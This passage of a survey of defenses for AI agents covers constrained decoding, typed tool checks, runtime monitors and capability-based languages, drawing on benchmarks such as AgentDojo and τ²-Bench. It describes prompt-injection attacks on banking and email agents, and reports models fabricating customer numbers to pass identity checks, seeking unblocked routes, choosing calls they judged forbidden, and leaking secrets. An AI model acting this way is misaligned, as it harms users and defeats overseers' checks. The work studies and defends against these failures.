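Each Z is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the probability of the correct answer. If the model would have written the correct answer 30% of the time, and the mask removes a fifth of the probability at one step, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%.

This is compatible with the distortion in the example of A and B. A correct answer that starts with B keeps its original probability, because the mask blocks nothing at any step leading to it. But all the probability of the invalid outputs goes to the few valid ones that start with A. Masking therefore does no worse than free writing in this case, though much worse than keeping only the valid outputs of free writing. The TypeScript results don't contradict the proof either, since that tool did not permit every correct program.

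Nguyen and colleagues tested constrained decoding on eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish constraints on an answer's format from "validity constraints", which add knowledge about the answer. For example, one task asks for the last letters of four names, so a validity constraint allows only four-letter answers. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding. Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, but most of the evidence for them comes from this letter task and a longer version of it.

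The proof does not cover constraints on the reasoning itself, and these constraints may exclude steps a model needs. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a mathematics competition by 6.6%. Several models also still did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely. On the letter task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 45.4% when it reasoned inside JSON and 66.1% when it reasoned freely and a second model then extracted the answer under the same kinds of constraint. Nguyen and colleagues disagree with earlier work about the cause, but their results support CRANE's design, in which the model reasons freely and then gives a constrained answer.

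### Training a model to work within a grammar

A designer can also train the model so that its output needs less correction by the mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the mask can lead to a wrong answer. In its example, the model's most likely next words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar permits neither. The most likely permitted word is "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

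GrammarRL has the model write several valid outputs for each input and trains it towards the better ones, without using correct answers for comparison. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output on how likely it is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from it.

Tuccio and colleagues tested three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation into written sign-language labels, classification of scientific abstracts, and extraction of names from text. Training raised scores by an average of 9.8 points, with individual gains from 1.0 to 22.8, compared with an untrained model that always takes the most likely permitted token. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and continues the most promising, is a stronger alternative that uses about three times as much computation per answer. Based on the published scores, the average gain over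 beam search is only about 3.6 points, and beam search remained better at extracting names.

Each half of the score worked badly in some cases when used alone. When training used only the measure of how well the input could be reconstructed, the largest model's score for extracting names fell from 75.2% to 59.7%. All of its outputs were valid, but training had favoured ones that did well on an incomplete objective. Like the templates in program repair, the grammar narrowed the search without making the objective reliable. Training also has to start again whenever the grammar changes, so the method is less suitable for an agent whose permissions vary by task.

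### A valid payment to the wrong person

Suppose a bank's grammar requires a payment order to contain an 18-digit account number and an amount with two decimal places. Constrained decoding can guarantee both, but the order may still pay a thief, because the format of an account number doesn't show who owns the account or whether the customer wants to pay that person. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that its own method could produce syntactically valid but malicious tool calls and database queries.

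Constrained decoding hardly restricts a field that accepts any text, such as the body of an email. Checking a tool call against a schema after the model has written it has the same limitations, because the check also examines only the call's form.

Designers can narrow the gap by putting facts about the task into the grammar. If the customer has asked to pay Alice, the grammar can allow only Alice's account number. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CoDA that does this to defend agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file, message or web page that the agent reads.

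In one example, a user asks a banking agent to update an address from a file. The file also contains an instruction to redirect a recurring payment to another account. The undefended agent did both, while the agent with CoDA updated only the address.

CoDA works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and revise it repeatedly instead of writing from left to right. Before the agent reads anything an attacker could have changed, a person or another model writes a policy based on the user's request. The policy lists the tools the agent may use and the kinds of rule that apply to sensitive fields, such as payees or web addresses. At each revision, CoDA finds these fields in the current draft and suppresses every token that doesn't fit an authorised value.

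CoDA has to check each value as a whole. If the model writes "Alice" as "Al" and "ice", and "Bob" as "B" and "ob", checking each part separately would also allow "Alob". CoDA therefore stores the authorised values as a tree of permitted combinations. When it corrects a tool's name, it can also make the model rewrite the details that belonged to the wrong tool.

Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. Their attacker could try up to 100 versions of each injection and improve them after seeing what the agent did. The table gives the results for the model DiffusionGemma.

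| Tasks | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, human-checked policies | Successful attacks, model-written policies | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, human-checked policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.2% | 0% | 0% | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Workspace | 28.6% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 51.7% |
| Travel | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% | 68.8% |
| Banking | 77.8% | 0% | 9.0–12.5% | 54.2% | 44.4% |

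The human-checked policies stopped every attack, but people had revised them over several rounds, partly in response to tests. Cardei and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper limit rather than as something a company could readily produce for every request. The model-written policies are more realistic. In banking, 51–55% of tasks were completed under them, more than under the human-checked policies, but about a tenth of attacks succeeded.

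The experiments also compared CoDA with a version that applied the same policy only to the final draft. That version stopped almost as many attacks, with 1.6% succeeding on Slack and none elsewhere, but the agent completed no banking tasks. The security came mainly from the policy. Applying it as the model wrote kept the agent useful, because the model could adapt the rest of its draft to the corrected field.

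In the banking tasks, the designer can't always tell which values to authorise. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file. CoDA can't take the payee's account number from the request because the number is in the file, which an attacker may have changed. The rule on payees then has no effect, so the agent can enter any account. In the travel and office tasks, CoDA instead withholds the action until it has an authorised value from an approved source. This is safer, but the agent can't do the task if no such source exists.

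The sensitive fields listed for banking include payees and new passwords but not amounts, so an attacker might still be able to make the agent pay the right person too much. Cardei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can steer an agent among the actions its policy allows, and they exclude rules that require the system to interpret a text's meaning.

*AGDecode* (2026) goes further in constraining meaning by checking safety properties of C programs as the model writes them. Its proof of correctness assumes an ideal verifier, and some tokens take much longer to check than others. Such checks work only for properties that a designer can state in logic, which excludes conditions such as "the customer wants to pay this person."

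### What free reasoning leaves unrestricted

Letting a model reason freely preserves its ability to solve problems, but the grammar then restricts only the system's output. The model can still reason its way to the most harmful answer the grammar permits. This doesn't matter if every permitted answer is harmless, but if the grammar permits payments to any account, the reasoning may determine who gets the money.

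The guarantee also depends on nothing else acting on the reasoning. As with a question-answering AI that chooses from a fixed list, the restriction has to cover everything outsiders can observe. An operator who reads the reasoning for signs of trouble is exposed to whatever it contains, including attempts at persuasion. If one agent passes its reasoning to another, the second agent receives unrestricted text, which can include an instruction that the first agent picked up from a malicious file.

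## Which rules can typed tool interfaces enforce?

A typed tool interface is a set of functions that an agent may call, whose arguments must have declared types and pass declared checks. It can enforce a rule if a program can decide, before a call runs, whether the call would break the rule. For example, a payment tool can check who owns an account because it is ordinary software with access to the bank's records, whereas a grammar can require a payment order to contain an account number but can't look up the owner. Many company rules can be checked by a program before a call runs. For a general-purpose agent, it is less clear that anyone can write down the rules.

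### One call to cancel a ticket

Suppose a customer called Maria asks an airline's agent to cancel her ticket. The model writes a call to a function named "cancel_ticket", with a ticket number and a customer number. The harness then works through these steps:

1. It checks that the function exists and that both arguments have the right type. A call with a date in place of the ticket number goes no further.
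2. It looks up the ticket and compares the owner with the customer number in the call.
3. It checks that the customer has not already flown any part of the journey.
4. If the call passes, the harness cancels the ticket. If not, it leaves the booking alone and returns the reason to the model, which can then offer Maria something else.

The example follows one in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), which presents three studies from Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers worked with τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's original cancellation function takes only a ticket number. The rule against cancelling a flown ticket appears only in the model's prompt, so an agent that overlooks it can still cancel the ticket. Hong and colleagues added the customer number as an input to the function, along with the missing checks.

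In their version, the model supplies the customer number. If it enters the owner's number instead of Maria's, the check will pass for a ticket that isn't hers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes similar failures on τ-Bench, the benchmark's predecessor, where models made up customer numbers that passed identity checks. Models also found other unsafe routes after a check had blocked the direct one, as expected from the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. The airline can prevent the customer-number failure by taking the number from Maria's login.

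### Why the check belongs outside the model

If the airline instead leaves its rules in the prompt and relies on the model to follow them, the model can recognise that an action is forbidden and choose it anyway. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using three open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote simulated workplace scenarios and gave each one to the models in two forms. In one, the model labelled a proposed tool call ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose its next action from several candidate calls.

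The main test used 60 scenarios in which the tool would have carried out the forbidden call. Qwen3-32B correctly labelled the call BLOCK but still preferred it in 16 scenarios. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B did so in 35 and Gemma3-27B in all 60. A model "preferred" a call if it gave that call a higher probability than the alternatives, after an adjustment for length. The models did not execute any calls, so these counts don't measure how often a working agent would break a rule.

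When the models chose an action, their internal states still contained information about which calls were forbidden. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise forbidden calls from a model's internal state while it was judging, then applied it to the state while the model was choosing. At the best layer of each model, the classifier ranked a forbidden case above a permitted one 76–88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then altered the internal state in the direction that pushes a model's judgement towards BLOCK. At the standard strength, this had at most 3.6% as much effect on the choice of action as an alteration derived from the choice itself, and in Gemma the effect was in the wrong direction.

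When the researchers wrote "Safety judgment: BLOCK" into the prompt themselves, the models' preferences shifted strongly away from the forbidden call, so a warning from a separate checker can help. A check inside the tool keeps the booking unchanged whatever the model prefers, so it doesn't depend on the model responding to a warning.

A model may also lack the facts it needs to apply a rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put hand-written checks in front of the tools in τ²-Bench's airline tasks. In one task, the customer gives a false time to obtain a cancellation that the rules prohibit. Two older OpenAI models handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The check read the actual time from the database, so the customer's false claim did not affect it.

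### Rules in 80 benchmarks

A check needs a precise rule to enforce. In the first of the Carnegie Mellon studies, Hong and colleagues looked for such rules in benchmarks, which strongly influence what developers try to improve. Their search of papers up to March 2026 returned 553 results, and they selected the 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of agents with tools. They counted a rule as verifiable if someone could tell from a record of the agent's actions whether the agent had obeyed it.

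| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38 | 11 |
| Goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks only | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 25 |

Benchmarks in the first row require common sense. For example, AgentHarm requires an agent to refuse to forge a passport, though no instruction tells the agent that safety takes priority over the user's request. A typical goal with undefined terms is to refuse anything "unsafe". A program can't enforce that until someone defines "unsafe", and benchmarks define it differently. One requires an agent to always ask permission before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social setting makes sharing appropriate.

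### Six kinds of check

The second study examined how many verifiable rules ordinary code can enforce. Hong and colleagues call checks of this kind "symbolic guardrails", in contrast to "neural guardrails", in which another model judges the agent's behaviour. They considered six kinds:

| Check | Example for an airline |
|---|---|
| API validation | Compare the ticket's owner with the customer before cancelling |
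| Schema constraint | Reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the customer |
| Temporal logic | Block all other tools until the customer has logged in |
| Information flow | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | Have fixed software, rather than the model, ask the customer to confirm |
| Response template | Show a prewritten summary after a cancellation |

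They applied these to the rules for τ²-Bench's airline agent, CAR-bench's in-car voice assistant and MedAgentBench's medical records agent. They excluded sentences that only gave information or described something outside the agent's control. They judged that code could enforce 42 of the remaining 51 rules for the airline agent, 17 of 18 for the car assistant and 34 of 57 for the medical agent, or 93 of 126 (74%) in total.

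Most of the checks are simple. API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable airline rules, 65% of the car ones and 47% of the medical ones. Schema constraints, confirmations and templates bring the total to 88 of the 93 enforceable rules, or 95%. The other five, all medical, need temporal logic or information flow control, which take more work to build.

Four kinds of rule resisted:

- rules about manner, such as a neutral tone;
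- rules against making things up, such as a ban on information that came from neither the customer nor a tool;
- rules that prescribe an order of conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before those of the trip;
- rules that need common sense, such as offering compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it.

A designer can sometimes replace such a rule with one that code can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but a customer who writes "I'd like my money back for the delay" would get nothing despite having asked explicitly. The airline would have to tell customers which word to type, or accept that the check enforces a different policy from the one it wanted.

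The 74% figure depends on which rules Hong and colleagues counted. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so they had one language model write 50 rules and took another 38 from an automated hazard analysis. For the two policies that came with their benchmarks, the share is higher, at 59 of 69 rules, or 86%. The count also gives a rule about tone the same weight as a rule about drug doses. A rule that code could enforce may still need an expert to complete it. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical rules because they did not know details such as the right dosage units for each drug.

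### Violations and task success

In the third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks, and all the agents had the full policy in their prompts. The last column gives the probability of a difference in success at least as large as the one observed if the checks had no effect.

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Runs with a violation, with checks | Success, no checks | Success, with checks | p-value for success |
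|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.72 | below 0.01 |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.67 | below 0.01 |

The zeros follow from how Hong and colleagues counted violations. They ran the same checks silently and noted when the checks would have refused a call, so the count has to be zero when the checks do refuse those calls. Neither column includes violations that the checks miss or breaches of rules that code can't enforce. The informative figures are those without checks, because they show how often a model broke rules in its prompt. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, the researchers could not classify another 10% of runs, so the true figure is between 20% and 30%.

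The evidence on task success is mixed. GPT-5's improvement on τ²-Bench amounts to one extra task out of 50. That gain and GPT-4o's larger one could be due to chance, but the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench are unlikely to be. Hong and colleagues could afford few repetitions because one run of a benchmark costs about $80, and they note that tests of this size may detect only large effects. The results therefore make a large loss of usefulness unlikely on these tasks, but they don't rule out a small one.

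Checks could improve success because the model reads why the tool blocked an action and then tries a permitted one. Hong and colleagues saw this in records of the runs. The task design probably contributes too. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests another kind of checker on the same airline benchmark, counts 24 of the benchmark's 50 tasks as requests that the agent should refuse. On those tasks, a tool that blocks the forbidden change prevents the most obvious way to fail.

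MedAgentBench also provides a small test of narrow tools without any checks. In the original benchmark, the agent writes its own web requests with two general tools, one for reading data and one for sending it. Hong and colleagues replaced these with eight functions, one for each kind of request that the records system accepts. Violations fell from 39% to 23%, and from 78% to 62% on tasks in which the user tries to manipulate the agent. Success also fell, from 0.64 to 0.59, but rose to 0.67 when the checks were added. The difference between 0.67 and the 0.64 achieved with the two general tools is not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

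### Checks that are wrong

Reddy and colleagues found a clearer gain in success. Four hand-written checks raised gpt-4o-mini's success on the 50 airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 runs per task gave almost the same improvement. The share of tasks the model completed five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment. The checks and tasks came from the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on tasks that the people who wrote the checks had not seen.

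Nearly all of the improvement came from one check, on whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. It refused 161 calls, all correctly. But code applies a rule the same way every time, even if the programmer has misunderstood it. The check on baggage allowances refused 42 calls, only two of them correctly.

A correct refusal also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes its task. In one of the airline tasks, gpt-4o-mini repeatedly ran into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. The checks didn't improve results on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce many of the rules. Reddy and colleagues' software lets a call through if the check itself crashes, which prevents needless refusals but means the rule isn't guaranteed to hold in those cases.

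*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to turn a written policy into checks, for companies with hundreds of rules that may not want to write every check by hand. The model's first attempts were often unusable. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools needed to log in. Another rule required the customer's approval for eight tools that only read information. The program looks for such faults automatically, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

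Yu and colleagues scored the result against a separate set of rules, so zero violations was not inevitable. The share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. The airline's starting figure drops to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of its confirmation rule. The remaining violations are a better guide than Hong and colleagues' zeros to what happens when the checks differ from the intended policy.

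### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Some policies can't be enforced by checking the next call, however well the check is written. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a system step by step and stopping it just before a violation. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

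Let A(s) mean that the run s is acceptable. Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce a policy only if three things are true:

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A system obeys it exactly when A(s) is true for every run s that the system can produce.
2. Later steps can't repair a violation. If A(t) is false for an unfinished run t, then A is also false for every continuation of t.
3. Every violation happens after a finite number of steps. If A(s) is false, then A is already false for some finite beginning of s.

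A policy that meets these conditions is called a safety property, a technical term for a requirement that some definite bad thing never happens. One example is "Never cancel a flown ticket". Another is Schneider's rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for that rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it permits everything, and after the first read it moves to "file read", where it permits everything except sending.

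The rule "Every customer who pays receives a ticket" fails the second condition. Just after payment, the customer has no ticket, though the next step could provide one. Stopping the system there prevents an honest sale, but if the monitor lets it continue, the ticket may never come. Schneider notes that a monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else before delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver.

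Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to agents whose actions can't be undone. A mechanism could enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment back until its confirmation arrived, but a check that must allow or refuse the payment at once can't enforce it. The designer can often avoid the problem by changing the interface, for instance with a single function that both takes the payment and issues the ticket.

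Rules about secrets can fail the first condition. Suppose an agent greets a caller with "Hello" if a certain passenger has a medical condition and "Hi" if not. The leak appears only when someone compares the two conversations, but a monitor observes only the run that takes place. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) makes this point about current guardrails for agents, which also check one run at a time. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on outside email once an agent has read a confidential document, and tracking how information moves inside a program allows finer distinctions.

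Some rules have the right form but still can't be enforced. "Answer every customer within 60 seconds" has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor can't keep the 60 seconds from passing. With "Never email personal data to anyone who is not on the approved list", as with the rule against misleading emails, only a fallible judge can recognise a violation. Ray shows that, for any given information, there is a limit to how far a designer can reduce missed violations without also blocking more permitted emails.

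Schneider's monitors must also receive every relevant step the system takes, and the system must not be able to alter them. Both requirements are fairly easy to meet for an airline agent that can only call the airline's own functions, but they may not be met for an agent that can edit files on the computer where the checks run.

### Can anyone write rules for a general-purpose agent?

None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that nobody could write a complete set. They reason that a designer can go through the limited range of tasks and tools of a domain-specific agent in advance, but cannot do this for a general-purpose agent.

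The rule about messages and files holds only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels" of a system. An airline agent may have only one function that can send anything, but an agent with a command line can send an email, upload a file, publish code or save a document in a shared folder, and each program it installs may add another way.

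Someone also has to decide on the rules before an interface can enforce them. The airline had already decided not to refund flown tickets, so the designer only had to translate that decision into code. Nobody has made such decisions for everything a general-purpose assistant might do, and they would differ between users.

The other explanation is that researchers have not tried. Twenty of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents also lacked verifiable rules for the agent, even though their tasks and tools are limited, so a missing policy is weak evidence that nobody could write one. All five benchmarks with such rules were domain-specific, which would have only about a 0.2% chance of happening if the five were spread at random over all 80. But four of the five are about customer service, where companies already have written policies, so the pattern may be due as much to that field's habits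 as to a general difference between kinds of agent.

Hong and colleagues tried to write rules for the other domain-specific benchmarks but gave up. CRMArena-Pro, which tests an agent that handles sales records, has one task where the agent should refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is worth pursuing, and another where it should answer a nearly identical question. No consistent rule fits both. The difficulty arose because the benchmark's designers had not settled what the agent should do, which could happen with any kind of agent.

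A general-purpose agent could also have new rules for each task. Hong and colleagues doubt that this would work, because users won't write precise rules for every request, and a model that writes them may get them wrong. Yu and colleagues compared Progent, which has a language model write the permissions for each request, with their own system, NOMOS, whose rules stay the same for every request. On AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 5.6% with Progent and never with NOMOS. Without attacks, the agent completed 79.2% of its tasks with no defence, 62.5% with Progent and 70.8% with NOMOS. Yu and colleagues had to supply the banking policy themselves because AgentDojo has none.

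Twelve of Progent's 16 remaining failures came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account and so leave the same gap as in CoDA's banking tasks. NOMOS applied a fixed rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has named or paid before. That rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent instead sent the money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rule permits.

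The number of ways a general-purpose agent can act is therefore a stronger argument against complete rules than the number of benchmarks. This argument doesn't rule out incomplete rules for particular resources. Even when the MedAgentBench agent wrote its own web requests, Hong and colleagues' checks could classify about 90% of its runs, because every request went to one records system with eight known functions. A hospital can check any request that reaches its own records, including those from a general-purpose agent, but it can't check what the agent sends to other websites and programs.

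## Can an agent write programs freely and still be held to safe effects?

An agent can write any program with little risk if its programs can change very little outside themselves. The main reply to the argument from open-endedness is therefore to restrict the effects of programs without restricting what they compute. An effect is anything a program does beyond computing a value, such as writing a file or sending a message. Nobody can list every program that might add up a year's invoices, but each can pass on the total only through a file, a screen, a network connection or some other route the computer provides.

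Restricting the effects a program can access avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem. A designer doesn't need to predict whether a program will send an email if the program has no access to anything that sends one. The designer still has to work out which effects a task needs, and whether information that enters through one permitted effect can leave through another.

### Small languages for rules

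One way to restrict effects is to write rules about them in a small formal language. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give this example for an agent that can make bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the agent is about to make a transfer, AgentSpec checks whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark means "not", so a transfer to anyone else waits until the user approves it. Every rule consists of an event, some conditions and a response. A response can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or have the model reconsider.

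A person who doesn't program can read such a rule and notice a mistake in it, and software can check the rule in a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 rules for an agent that controls a robot arm. Without the rules, the agent carried out 79% of the tasks that involved dropping or breaking things. With them, it carried out none of the dangerous tasks in any of ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the rules were based on descriptions of the risks in the benchmark, so the results are weak evidence that rules would prevent dangers nobody has described.

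The language can be small because ordinary code handles the difficult part. Somebody has to write the function "is_to_family_member", and the rule is only as good as that function. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote these functions, one that should have protected important system files recognised only the files in its examples. Another, meant to prevent unsafe pouring, banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant.

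AgentSpec permits whatever its rules don't cover, so its rules work as a deny list. Progent, which also has a small rule language, blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of the user's recent emails on the messaging service Slack. A language model proposes rules that also let the agent read emails, look up the user's Slack account and post messages.
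3. The account turns out to be called "alice", so the model narrows the rule on posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call, because no rule allows the agent to send email.
5. The agent posts the summary to "alice" and finishes the task.

Progent's rule language is simple enough for a logic solver to determine whether new rules allow more than the old ones. No method can do this for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language. Progent applies narrower rules automatically but requires approval for wider ones, so an attacker who fools the model can't gain permissions without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Yu and colleagues' figure of 5.6% for Progent covers only the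 banking tasks.

Approval protects the user only if the approver can tell a legitimate request from an attack, and both arrive in the text that tools return. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an attack in a tool's result may lead Progent to relax its rules, and that people make mistakes when writing the rules by hand. Progent also doesn't cover attacks meant to change what the agent tells its user.

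Rules about single calls also make it hard to track information from one call to the next. In the example, the agent may send "alice" any text. If the user had wanted the summary posted in a company-wide channel, a rule could have specified the channel but not which parts of the emails were fit to post there.

### Object capabilities and types

A more general method lets the agent write in an ordinary programming language and relies on the compiler, which checks and translates code before it runs, to reject forbidden effects. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one such system, TACIT, at EPFL and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. The agent writes in a restricted version of Scala 3 but can still use loops, recursion and its own functions.

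TACIT controls effects with object capabilities, which are values that a program can't forge and that each grant access to one resource. Most languages let any line of code open a file by name, but a TACIT program needs a capability for the folder for every operation on the files inside. Network connections and external commands also require capabilities. The restricted language leaves out features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as an instruction to treat one kind of value as another.

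The compiler tracks capabilities through types, which describe what kind of value something is. For example, `String -> Int` is the type of a function that takes text and returns a whole number. Scala's types can also record which capabilities a function holds. If f is a capability to write to a file, a function that writes text to that file has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns no useful value. The compiler works out most of these sets of capabilities itself.

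A function that holds no capabilities is called "pure". It can do any calculation on its input, but it can only return the result. If C(g) is the set of capabilities that a function g holds, a function that runs g and then h holds at most C(g) ∪ C(h). Combining any number of pure functions this way therefore produces another pure function. Similarly, any sequence of compare-and-swap steps keeps every item in the list.

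The recorded set may include capabilities that the function never actually uses, so the compiler, like other type checkers, rejects some harmless programs.

Types also prevent a program from keeping a capability for too long. A capability for a folder lasts only for one block of code. If the block returned a function that held the capability, the program could call that function later and still use the folder. The compiler rejects such a program because the function's type would have to name a capability that doesn't exist outside the block.

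For secret data, TACIT adds a wrapper called `Classified`. When a program reads a classified file, it receives the text inside this wrapper and has no operation for taking it out. It can transform the text with `map`, which accepts only pure functions and wraps the result again. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user's screen shows the text, but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

### Summarising secret contracts

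Odersky and colleagues use the example of a company that wants an agent to compare classified contracts and summarise what has changed. The agent runs on a cloud model that must not see the contracts. A second model, which the company trusts, may read them but has no tools. The agent writes a program that does the following:

1. It reads the old and new contracts, which arrive in wrappers.
2. It applies a pure function that finds the differences, and the result stays wrapped.
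3. It passes the wrapped differences to the trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary.
4. It writes the summary to a protected file, where the user can read it.

In simplified form, with `doc` standing for a wrapped text, the compiler accepts this line:

```
val summary = chat("Summarize:", doc)
```

The function `chat` calls the trusted model. When its input is wrapped, so is its output. The compiler rejects this line:

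```
doc.map { text => println(text) }
```

The function inside the braces prints the contract, and printing requires a capability. The function's set of capabilities is therefore not empty, but `map` accepts only functions whose set is empty. The compiler reports the mismatch and nothing runs. In the experiments, an agent wrote a line of the same form to print a secret GitHub key, and the compiler rejected it for this reason.

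A sandbox would probably not stop the agent from leaking the contract to the cloud model that runs it, because the agent has permission both to read the contract and to send text to that model. TACIT tracks each value separately, so it can stop the leak without blocking every outside message after the agent reads a contract.

The wrapper also protects the agent from instructions hidden in a contract, because the model that writes the program never reads the contract. The trusted model does read it, and the hidden instructions could mislead it into writing a false summary, but it has no tools to do anything else.

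### Tests of TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents could leak API keys and other secrets from a software project. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with ten hidden attacks each, for 120 trials. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets, sometimes while posing as an administrator. They ran each model through all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it. The table gives the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

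| Model | Trials | With the wrapper | Without the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 with hidden attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 requests for secrets | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All 131 | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 with hidden attacks | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 requests for secrets | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | All 131 | 100% | 91.6% |

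Without the wrapper, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in eleven. The wrapper is designed to prevent leaks, so its perfect scores mainly test whether the software has obvious faults. By themselves, 131 trials without a leak only rule out a leak rate above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The argument from types, which doesn't depend on the model, is stronger evidence.

Both agents completed more of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet completed 99.2% with it and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without. Sonnet's large gain may be an artefact of the set-up, because without the wrapper it often ran out of time or paused to warn the user about an attack.

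On AgentDojo, two other models each faced 963 attacks with TACIT, and only one attack counted as successful. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker had recommended another. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task success as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where data came from while a program runs. With the model o4-mini-high, however, TACIT completed 52.9% of the office tasks against CaMeL's 81.4%, and 47.6% of the Slack tasks against CaMeL's 68.6%.

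Purity also causes a difficulty in AgentDojo's banking tasks. To pay a bill from a file, the agent needs an effect whose details come from wrapped text, but a pure function can't have effects. The published interface for these tasks seems to avoid the problem by declaring the payment function without a capability, and the agent's instructions mention side effects inside `map`. If so, a program can pay whatever account is listed on the bill, and an attacker who altered the account number could still receive the money, as was also possible under CoDA's rule on payees.

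Two further benchmarks tested whether agents perform worse when they must write restricted Scala instead of calling tools in the usual way. On τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks, all three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher in Scala. At most 7.9% of their programs needed correction after an error. On the 300 software tasks in SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax's success fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five tasks that could easily be due to chance.

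These results suggest that the language itself does not hinder agents much. Some of the gain on τ²-bench may come simply from letting the agent write code, since the agent in the usual set-up made separate tool calls. The results are weaker evidence about how much strict limits on effects would reduce performance. In the airline tasks, the function that cancels a booking still took only a booking number, so the types would not have stopped an agent from cancelling a flown ticket. In the software tasks, the agent could still run external commands.

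### What the compiler can't guarantee

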